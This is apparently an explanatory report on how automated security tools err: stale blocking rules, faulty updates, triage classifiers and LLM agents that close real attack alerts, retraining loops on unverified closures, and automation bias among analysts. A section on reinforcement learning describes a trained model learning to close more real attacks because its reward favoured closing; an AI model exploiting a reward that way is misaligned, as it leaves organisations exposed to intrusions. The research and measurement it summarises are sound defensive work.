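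The rules first looked for a fingerprint, a combination of technical traits that had been common in abusive traffic, and then applied a second test based on how people use GitHub. They blocked only the 0.5% to 0.9% of fingerprint matches that also failed the second test. Wrong blocks made up three to four of every 100,000 requests overall.

That share is tiny, but the speed model multiplies it by the traffic of a very large site. On a site with a billion requests a day (an invented figure), 0.003% would be 30,000 wrong blocks a day, or about 21 a minute. The system at the start of this section made only ten a minute, and someone stopped it after half an hour. GitHub doesn't say how long its rules had been blocking legitimate users.

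Here the rules failed, and GitHub's account doesn't involve a learned model. The cause is the same concept shift that affects models, since a pattern that once indicated abuse had come to include ordinary visitors. GitHub considers the rules correct at the time engineers added them. During an attack, a broad rule that stops a few real users can easily be worth its cost. Once the attack is over the same rule has almost no benefit, and the cost continues until somebody deletes it. (Expiry dates are the obvious remedy.)

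GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media, because an error rate of 0.003% is hard to see on a chart of all traffic. The blocked visitors were also logged out, so they were less likely to be customers with a support contact. Finding the rule that blocked them took more work, because several layers of GitHub's systems can block a request and each keeps its logs in a different format. Engineers started from the times in users' reports, followed the requests through two sets of logs, and then matched them to the rules.

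### Outages from faulty updates

Some of the best-known outages involving security software happened without any wrong judgement about an attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update containing data about what its software should detect. The software crashed when it read the data, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Cloudflare's new proxy failed in much the same way. CrowdStrike's software hadn't classified the computers as compromised or isolated them, so more accurate detection wouldn't have prevented the crash.

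The US outages of November 2026 are another case that people could easily mistake for AI blocking the wrong traffic. Within about a week, Microsoft 365 failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, Chase customers had trouble reaching their money, and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network went down. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of these organisations blamed failed system upgrades and none called it an attack. Three anonymous sources had told the Washington Sun that the upgrades were rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), the secretary of homeland security describes new technology being pushed onto very old computer systems, and rules out a cyberattack with "98 percent certainty".

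The claim about patches was weak at first. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published on 18 November, rated it misleading because explanations from the FAA, the NSA and JPMorgan, which owns Chase, contradicted it. Named sources soon supported the claim. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). On 24 November the chief executive of Bank of America blamed recent banking problems on real-time AI security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). US officials gave the same explanation, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

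The explanation is credible for the banks but fits Microsoft 365 poorly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that a software fix contributed to the outage, but that its rollout had begun more than three months earlier with no visible effect. Hurry in November therefore can't have caused the problem. The chief executive of the security company Sophos similarly thinks that preventive patching and reconfiguration explain much, but not all, of the recent disruption (Alspach, 2026, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks*).

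If the explanation is right, AI contributed by increasing the number of changes that people had to make. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in 100 breaks something (again an invented figure), that is 14 failures a month instead of about two, even if staff handle each fix as carefully as before. They may also have become less careful. A director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test each update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime.

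## Why do AI systems close alerts about real attacks?

A wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until the intruder does visible damage, whereas customers noticed Cloudflare's outage within minutes. Three kinds of automation wrongly close alerts: classifiers trained to reproduce analysts' past decisions, suppression rules based on past alerts that were harmless, and triage agents that stop investigating too soon.

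### Classifiers that imitate analysts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos uses to triage alerts for the organisations it monitors. For each new alert, AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would add it to an investigation. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before any analyst sees it.

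Most of the input to AACT's model is a record of what analysts did with similar alerts. For each category of alert, AACT calculates the share that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, at this customer and across all customers. It does the same for each account and machine named in the alert, and keeps the highest share. It also uses the time since the category last appeared at this customer. These figures update within five minutes of an analyst's decision, so the scores can reflect a new trend without retraining.

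Suppose analysts have closed 200 alerts about a remote-access tool in the past month because the customer's own IT staff use it. If an intruder then uses the same tool, the new alert has an investigation rate of zero. It may still get a high score if the intruder's account or machine has recently appeared in other suspicious alerts. AACT also assigns a rate of zero to a category that is new to the customer, so the model needs its other inputs, such as the rate at other customers, to distinguish an unfamiliar alert from one that analysts always dismiss.

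Over six months AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It closed 1.36% of the alerts that were worth investigating. Sophos measures this miss rate by sending analysts a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The sample also provides labels for later training, much as Stripe's sample of flagged payments did. Sophos doesn't train the model on alerts that AACT closed, so the model doesn't learn from its own decisions.

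In one six-month set of Sophos data, analysts investigated 161,886 alerts. If AACT wrongly closed 1.36% of them, that would be about 2,200 false closures, although Turcotte and colleagues put the rate in live use at less than one a week for each customer. Most false closures did little harm, because an attack usually triggers several alerts and AACT passed on another one. In two cases it passed on none of the alerts and missed the whole security event.

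Both misses happened because analysts had labelled alerts wrongly. The 1.36%, like CrowdStrike's accuracy figure, comes from comparing the software with analysts, so it leaves out any mistakes both make.

The breach of 3CX, which makes business phone software, shows how people come to dismiss true alerts. In March 2023 attackers hid malware in an update to the company's desktop app. Security software on customers' machines flagged the app, and customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum. Because the app was genuine, carried a valid signature and came from a known supplier, many people, and at first 3CX itself, took the alerts for false positives. About a week passed before security companies announced that the attack was real. A classifier trained on that week's decisions would have been more likely to close the next alert about the app. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites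 the earlier breach of the retailer Target as another case in which people overlooked true alerts.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exception for the harmless activity that triggers it. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years.

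One rule in the collection looks for programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added a one-line exception for one of Windows' own programs, which had been causing false alarms. That exception is fairly safe because it names a protected system folder, where an intruder needs special privileges to place a file. But an attacker without such privileges could satisfy 64% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location.

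Like GitHub's leftover blocking rules, these exceptions tend to stay because no one is responsible for removing them once the noise has been dealt with. Whoever removes one also has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies. Exceptions lasted just as long in rules that provided the collection's only coverage of an attack technique, which suggests that maintainers don't review the most dangerous exceptions first.

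These figures describe a shared collection, and a careful SOC may prune its own copy more often. The exceptions were also written by people, not a model. But an exception has much the same effect as a false closure and is harder to reverse, because the rule never raises an alert that someone could reopen.

Software can also learn exceptions. In Canale's simulated company network, a set of detection rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Software then spent 12 hours recording which rules each person or machine set off through harmless activity, and suppressed those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. Most SOCs would accept that trade-off, since nobody can investigate 4,310 false alarms a day. But the additional missed attacks are, by design, those that set off a rule already suppressed for the same person or machine, so intruders who behave like the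 account's owner benefit most.

### Agents that stop investigating too soon

An alert alone often contains too little information to judge, but a triage agent can search the logs for context before it decides. In a test reported in *CT0* (2026), a security model ranked groups of alerts using only their signatures and rough counts. Analysts who reviewed the top quarter of its ranking would see 6.0% of the groups that concerned attacks, compared with about 25% in a random quarter and 42.4% if the groups were ranked by count alone.

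*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* examines what agents do when they can search. The researchers built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded activity from a test network through a working SIEM. Their main test covers four days that include a staged attack, and 225 of its 1,247 alerts are attack-related. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then escalates or closes the alert.

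The study compared five ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some counts below are calculated from the study's rates and totals.

| Design | How the agent works | Attack alerts closed | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
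| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its decision, then revises it | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 67 more, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

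The agents often treated a search that found nothing as a sign that the alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Across all five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were about the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after empty searches was about as likely to be real as one picked at random. The empty results were therefore not evidence that an alert was harmless.

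An agent can easily get an empty result by searching the wrong records. Suppose an alert reports that an outside address is requesting hundreds of missing web pages. The agent searches the login records for that address and finds none, because a program that scans a website doesn't need to log in. The result is correct, but it doesn't show whether the address is scanning the site.

Longer investigations gave the agents more chances to make this mistake. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. ReAct and Direct-Prompt made similar decisions on the 120 attack alerts where both found records, escalating 79 and 85 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

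**Self-review.** Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. With Self-Refine, the agent corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 right answers wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 right answers wrong.

Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to closures, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new records since its first decision and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

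Closing an alert ends the investigation, so it ought to require at least as much evidence as escalating one. In four of the five designs, agents gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. This partly repeats the finding about empty searches, because an agent that finds something suspicious will tend to escalate. But none of the designs included an instruction to look harder before closing an alert.

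The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have missed only 11.6% of the attack alerts, but it would have sent analysts 27% of all alerts, including 143 harmless ones.

### A test dominated by web scans

These miss rates come from a single scenario and a narrow kind of attack. Scans of a web server for hidden directories or WordPress weaknesses account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Two detection rules about failed web requests also raised 220 of the attack alerts, and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this in advance could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest. That would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than any agent in the study achieved.

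The test therefore mostly measures whether an agent recognises a web scan as part of an attack. Public websites are scanned all the time, and some SOCs deliberately close alerts about scans. The rates are also based on alerts rather than attacks, so an agent that closed 91 alerts might still have escalated others from the same intruder. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. The findings about empty searches and self-review are more likely to apply elsewhere because they concern how an agent handles evidence, but they also come from only one model.

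### AIDA, the proposed remedy

The same researchers designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and decides what to search for.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search. It records in a permanent ledger whether the search returned records, found nothing or failed.
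3. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary, a language model with its own separate context, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for important evidence that is missing.
5. The Judge, also a language model, escalates only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It closes the alert only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless or the investigation was complete enough. Otherwise it can name what is missing and order another round, up to a limit of three.

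In one example, a mail account had seven successful logins within three minutes. The Strategist recommended escalating the alert because the timing suggested a script. The Adversary objected that every login came from the same internal address, with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier designs. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the total, and only 12 of the alerts AIDA escalated were harmless, so the extra work was almost entirely justified. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

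The argument between the models doesn't explain the lower miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert, so the review prevented false alarms but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had the same recall as the full system (92.6%) and used less than a fifth as much text.

Most of the gain in recall probably comes from how the Strategist searches and from its instructions. The instructions describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and include a warning that, for a scan, the alert's own contents may be the only evidence. The researchers refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so they may suit web scans especially well. Only five attack alerts concerned anything other than web scans, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to draw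 a conclusion from, but the misses are a reason to doubt that the 3.1% would hold for other attacks.

In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge can't run searches, and both accepted the incomplete evidence.

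AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model that runs it. In the 300-alert test, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's recall, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

Wei and colleagues also divided triage among several agents and escalated an alert if any line of investigation called for it. On their data, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.66 to 0.78 for alerts that needed action. They don't report recall separately, so their results don't show how many real attacks the system closed.

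### A language model as a filter

A language model can also misjudge evidence it already has, so better searching would not prevent every false closure. Canale tested this by giving two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, the evidence in advance. Other software combined weak signals into alerts, then attached up to 25 of the underlying events, along with facts such as the person's role and usual working hours. Each model judged the alerts. If a model called an alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed it.

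In one simulated two-day run, the earlier stages had detected 39 attacks. Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 each cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But Flash-Lite left 17 of the 39 attacks (44%) with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12 (31%). Both models closed an even larger share of the individual attack alerts, but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

The models mistook real traces of an attack for ordinary work. No answer cited an event that was missing from the input, so invented evidence wasn't the cause. The models' instructions listed harmless activities that look suspicious, which may have encouraged them to close alerts, whereas AIDA's instructions stressed the danger of closing them. Misleading text in the logs can also lead a model to the wrong verdict.

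Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 saved about 44 needless investigations and lost 12 attacks. At the costs used earlier, $100 for a needless investigation and $99,900 for a missed attack, that saves $4,400 and loses about $1.2 million. But the simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, or about one every three weeks, and the false alarms stayed the same, the expected loss would be only about $1,200 and the filter would pay for itself. (A fixed policy that limits which alerts the model may close can reduce the loss further.)

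### A reward that favoured closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the filtering. The model first learned from alerts with known answers (supervised training). It then produced its own answers, which a scoring rule rewarded or penalised (reinforcement learning). Canale left 10 of the 26 simulated attack types out of training to test how well the model handled types it hadn't seen.

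| Training | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | Familiar attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 36% | 11% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43% to 86% | 14% to 34% |
| Two supervised passes | 13% | 2% |

Every reinforcement-learning run made the model close more real attacks, while a second supervised pass made it close fewer. The reward offers a likely explanation. Leaving aside smaller terms for citing evidence, the model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to a person for review, and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If p is the probability of an attack, the average rewards are:

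closing: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

sending for review: p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earned a higher reward whenever p, the chance that it was an attack, was below 40%. The cost rule in the earlier example set that limit at 0.1%. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five would lower the reward's limit only to about 15%. When Canale tried this, two runs closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% under the original reward.

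Canale could not test this explanation directly, because the trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In a separate run where training included every attack type, it reduced the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%. The results on unfamiliar attacks matter more for a SOC, because it can't train a model on attacks that nobody has seen yet.

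### Breaches traced to an AI closure

None of these studies traces a named breach to an alert that an AI system closed. The closest examples are the two security events that AACT missed, but Turcotte and colleagues don't say who the victims were or whether the attackers did any damage.

The lack of a named case is weak evidence that such breaches don't happen. To confirm one, investigators would have to find the closed alert, show that it concerned the intrusion, and determine whether software or a person closed it. The victim would then have to publish the finding. Some products keep records that would help. Elastic's triage agent attaches a note to each alert with its verdict, confidence and reasons. Automatic closing is off by default, and customers who turn it on choose the minimum confidence required to close an alert. With a model like Canale's, which always reports 0.9, that minimum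 would either screen out no verdicts or prevent all automatic closing. Elastic's agent also uses the outcomes of earlier alerts, so a mistaken closure could influence later verdicts.

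## Does retraining on newer data solve the problem?

Retraining often fixes an outdated model, but it can also make the model miss attacks it used to catch. The result depends on how much the old model has degraded and where the new labels come from.

### Fourteen months of malware

Canale measured this decay on BODMAS, a public collection of about 134,000 Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained a detector on the first three months of programs and used it to score those from each later month. One copy of the detector was frozen, or never updated after training, while Canale retrained the other every month. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files.

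| Month | Harmless files flagged: frozen | Harmless files flagged: retrained | Malware missed: frozen | Malware missed: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| January 2020 | 0.35% | 0.34% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| February 2020 | 0.62% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| May 2020 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| July 2020 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| September 2020 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

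The frozen model still ranked files almost perfectly. In every month, a randomly chosen piece of malware had at least a 99.86% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless file. Yet in February the model flagged six times as many harmless files as intended. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so if the scores of harmless files gradually rise, more of them can cross a fixed threshold while still staying below nearly all the malware. Canale therefore recommends monitoring how often files cross the threshold as well as how well the model ranks them.

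By May the frozen model's false-positive rate had returned to 0.05% without retraining, so the winter's false alarms probably came from a temporary change in the harmless files. Retraining hardly helped in January, perhaps because the earlier months contained too few files like January's. In February it nearly eliminated the false alarms, but the retrained model missed almost three times as much malware. When a model still ranks files this well, moving the threshold may fix the problem with less work than retraining.

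Retraining helped most with new malware. Families absent from the original training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of monthly malware. The frozen model, which was not retrained, caught 70% to 96% of malware from these families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families. By July it was missing more than seven times as much malware as the retrained copy.

Network attack detectors can decay much faster. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a model's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.61 on the following year's data. The use of F1 may explain part of the difference, because F1 depends on a single threshold and falls when that threshold no longer fits, even if the model still ranks attacks above normal traffic.

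### How an update loop works

Instead of retraining on a schedule, a team can let software decide when to update. Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues built such a system, STRAL, for a model that passes alerts to analysts if they score above a threshold. It works in a loop:

1. A change detector called ADWIN watches the model's scores. It raises an alarm when recent scores differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.
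2. STRAL then selects up to 50 of the latest 5,000 alerts for an analyst to label. Half are those closest to the threshold, and half are those with the highest scores.
3. When it has at least 32 new labels, STRAL adjusts the model to fit them. It doesn't reuse the original training data or move the threshold.
4. The change detector pauses for 2,000 alerts and then starts again.

Selecting alerts this way saves analysts' time, but if the model gives a real attack a very low score, STRAL will almost never select it for labeling. The model therefore learns little from its most confident mistakes.

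A change in scores also doesn't prove that the meaning of the data has changed. Suppose 1% of failed-login alerts and 6% of web-scan alerts concern attacks, and the model scores them correctly. If web scans grow from 10% of alerts to 50%, the average score rises from 1.5% to 3.5% and ADWIN may raise an alarm, although the model doesn't need retraining. If intruders instead start causing half of the failed-login alerts, and those alerts look the same as before, the scores don't change and ADWIN raises no alarm, even though the model is now badly wrong. Updating the model can also cause a false alarm, because the update changes the scores.

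In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) examined 250 such alarms in streams they had built from recorded network traffic, and measured whether replacing the model after each alarm improved later detection. The size of the detected change had almost no correlation with the benefit (between −0.01 and 0.05). The old model's recent accuracy predicted the benefit much better (a correlation of about −0.7), with replacement helping more when accuracy was lower. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a less accurate model leaves more room for improvement. But a team needs labels to measure accuracy, whereas a change detector needs only scores.

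### Gained and lost detections

Suppose that, out of ten attacks, a frozen model detects attacks 1 to 5 and an updated model detects attacks 4 to 9. Recall rises from 50% to 60%. The update gained four detections (6 to 9) and lost three (1 to 3), but the recall figures show only the net gain of one.

Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues counted gains and losses on four streams of alerts, replayed in time order. They also tested Guard, an optional check that can reject an update. Each cell below gives the number of important alerts caught, then the number of false positives.

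| Alert stream | Important alerts | Frozen model | STRAL | STRAL with Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner, 1% setting | 60 | 59 / 14 | 59 / 11 | 59 / 11 |
| AMiner, 5% setting | 314 | 300 / 6 | 300 / 5 | 300 / 5 |
| Wazuh | 5,721 | 5,673 / 522 | 5,668 / 546 | 5,671 / 471 |
| NAD-CD | 16,077 | 5,805 / 1,400 | 6,477 / 3,517 | 5,805 / 1,400 |

On the first three streams, the frozen model already caught at least 95% of the important alerts, so updating it could help only a little. STRAL removed four false positives across the two AMiner streams and made the results on Wazuh slightly worse.

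NAD-CD, a collection of network alerts that Risto Vaarandi and Alejandro Guerra-Manzanares introduced in a 2026 study, is a harder test. According to Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, that study tested ways of updating an alert classifier with full or partial labels, and examined how these methods handled drift and how much labelling work they created for analysts.

STRAL raised recall on NAD-CD from 36.11% to 40.29%. It gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328, or 40.1% of those the frozen model had made. False positives rose by 2,117 (151.2%), about three for each of the 672 net extra detections. That could be a good trade if the extra detections were real attacks, but NAD-CD's labels mark alerts as important without confirming an attack. Even with more detections overall, STRAL could miss an intrusion that the frozen model caught if the lost detections include the only alert about it.

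The updates made STRAL better at catching new kinds of important alert but worse at catching familiar ones. Each NAD-CD alert lists the detection rule that raised it, and 392 of the 695 rules in the stream were absent from the training data. STRAL's recall on important alerts from those new rules rose from 18% to 32%, while its recall on alerts from familiar rules fell from 52% to 47%. One plausible reason for the drop is that each update trains STRAL only on the new batch of labels, without revisiting older attacks.

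A second experiment is consistent with that explanation. Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues retrained a different type of model on the original data plus all the new labels. It lost only 47 detections and gained 7,294, but false positives rose from 8 to 19,638. The high-scoring alerts that analysts label probably include an unusually large share of important ones, so training on them could raise a model's scores and produce more false positives if its threshold stays the same. Because the two experiments used different models and thresholds, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the old data.

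The 40.1% loss, measured on a 10% sample of NAD-CD, is the worst of several results. STRAL lost between 19% and 34% of the frozen model's detections in four other samples, and about 20% on the full data. Recall rose in all of these measurements. But when the researchers removed the rule's identity from the model's inputs, STRAL's updates lowered recall from 10.1% to 5.3%, so whether updating raises or lowers recall depends on which inputs the model receives.

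### What Guard prevented and what it cost

Guard compares each proposed update with the current model on alerts with known labels, and rejects the update if recall falls or the false-positive rate rises. On the NAD-CD sample, it rejected all 71 updates. This prevented every lost detection and every additional false positive, but it also prevented the 3,000 gains.

Guard used 3,550 labels, compared with 2,000 for STRAL alone, because STRAL's model stopped requesting labels once it reached its size limit. At five minutes a label, Guard's labels would take nearly 300 hours of work, and its model never changed. On the full NAD-CD data, Guard accepted one update out of 511. That update caught 1,935 additional important alerts with no losses and no new false positives, but the process took 25,550 labels. A real SOC would probably do worse, since every label in these experiments was correct and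 arrived immediately.

Guard's test is also biased toward the old model, because it compares both versions on past alerts, including some that the old model trained on. An update that would do better on next month's alerts but does slightly worse on last month's will fail. Updates that pass can still reduce detections. On Wazuh, Guard accepted seven of 15 updates and cut false positives by 9.8%, but lost two detections.

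### Testing a replacement on current traffic

A team can instead test the new model on current security events. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues did this with 32 labelled events, half of them attacks, and switched to the new model only if it did at least as well as the old one. A stricter version required the new model to do better. They judged the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless events passed.

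The test was most useful when the new model had learned from too few examples. On three public data sets, the researchers replaced a model trained on 2,000 examples each of attacks and harmless traffic, even though the traffic hadn't changed. New models trained on 512 examples of each lowered balanced accuracy by 0.24 to 1.70 points, and the strict test recovered most of that loss. New models trained on 2,000 of each did about as well as the old one, and the test added no measurable benefit on average. When the traffic changed, larger training sets helped mainly by reducing false positives.

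They also replayed recorded traffic in its original order 13 times, and updating the model every time never did worse than leaving it unchanged. In one replay, the old model's balanced accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. Updating without testing the replacement first improved it by 35 points, but requiring the test reduced the gain to 28, possibly because the test relied on traffic that was already slightly out of date. In another replay, the old model was still at 83%, and the strict test raised the gain from 8 points to 11. Testing a replacement therefore seems most useful while the current model still works. If the current model has failed, a delay can do more harm than a bad update.

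Attacks to label are also much harder to find in live traffic. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, finding 16 attacks for the test takes about 160,000 random inspections. In a simulation by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, starting with events that had already raised alerts made the search five to eight times shorter. An analyst would still have to inspect at least 20,000 events, and the alerts would not include attacks that every detector had missed.

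Michel and colleagues propose choosing inputs that stay stable over time, such as patterns of contact between machines, instead of waiting for a change and then updating the model. An attacker can switch tools easily, but scanning a network still means contacting many machines. On their own measure of how much detection a model retains, stable inputs scored 0.60 in the last test period, compared with 0.38 for ordinary traffic measurements. Stable inputs could make updates less urgent, but they can't help with attacks that create no unusual connections.

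### Closures that become labels

In a working SOC, many of the labels available for retraining are past closures, and the system being retrained may have made some of them. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts of one kind each month, and 20 come from real attacks. The triage model can't separate these 20 from the rest, and it closes half of all the alerts without review. Analysts find the ten attacks in the other half, but the ten in the closed half are labeled harmless.

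If engineers retrain on all 1,000 records, the new model learns that 1% of these alerts are attacks, when the true share is 2%, so it closes more of them. If it closes 75% the next month, analysts find only five attacks, and the following model learns a rate of 0.5%. Attacks are as common as before, but each new set of records contains fewer of them, and retraining more often only speeds up this decline. Meanwhile, the model's agreement with the records improves.

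Training only on the 500 alerts that analysts reviewed would give the correct attack rate in this example, because the model was equally likely to close attacks and harmless alerts. A real model sends analysts the more suspicious alerts, so reviewed alerts alone would make attacks look too common. Correcting for that requires people to check a random sample of the closed alerts.

Researchers have seen a similar loop in malware detection. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating detector got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels.

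### Elastic's 30 days of closures

A triage agent can repeat its own mistakes without retraining if it reads records of earlier cases. In Elastic's own SOC, when an alert arrives, software collects the cases that analysts closed in the past 30 days for the same detection rule. One agent looks for patterns in them, including cases where an analyst disagreed with the AI's verdict. Elastic instructs this agent to treat the analyst's reason for closing a case as the truth. A second agent investigates the new alert and reaches a verdict, and a third writes a summary for the analyst.

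Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% with no change to the model. Like CrowdStrike's accuracy figure, this measures agreement with the company's own analysts. Elastic also gave the agents written instructions for each rule and information about employees, such as who was about to leave, so the closure history may account for only part of the improvement.

The history is useful because it supplies a base rate, which a language model otherwise lacks. If 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts were false positives, the agent has good reason to require stronger evidence before escalating the next one. But suppose those 48 alerts came from IT staff using a remote-access tool that the company retired yesterday. Any further use is suspicious, yet for most of the next month the history will still make it look harmless. A shorter window would reflect the change sooner but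 contain fewer cases.

The 30-day limit removes an old mistake only if nobody repeats it. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert on day 1, that decision can support closing a similar alert on day 20, and the second closure then stays in the history until day 50.

After these changes, Elastic added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case with one click. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict this way, Elastic records it as correct, and the agents can use it as a precedent for the next 30 days. The reported accuracy could then rise simply because analysts accept more verdicts. How carefully analysts check a case before they click determines whether the case history corrects the agents' mistakes or repeats them.

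## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they miss more attacks when they can see that the system has called them harmless. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that an AI agent had wrongly labelled "not malicious", compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent.

### Automation bias

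*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition that separates two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a wrong block. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict resembles both, since the analyst follows wrong advice and overlooks a real attack.

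In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with software that warned them of errors. Correct advice reduced their errors by 58.8%, but incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it.

More accurate software can make people less careful. An analyst who has agreed with 200 correct verdicts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

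### Approving a block and reviewing a closure

When software needs a person's approval to block something, a slow reviewer gives a real intruder more time. If the software closes alerts first and a person reviews them afterwards, each alert stays closed unless the reviewer objects, so a careless reviewer leaves a real attack undiscovered.

Microsoft's phishing triage agent sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. It closes reports it classifies as harmless by itself, but analysts still approve the actions that Defender proposes against malicious emails. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reports are false alarms. Many organisations are more cautious about closures. Kohgadai reports that in Prophet Security's survey, 57% required a person to review every AI verdict before closure, and 40% had senior analysts check a sample.

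### Microsoft's phishing trial

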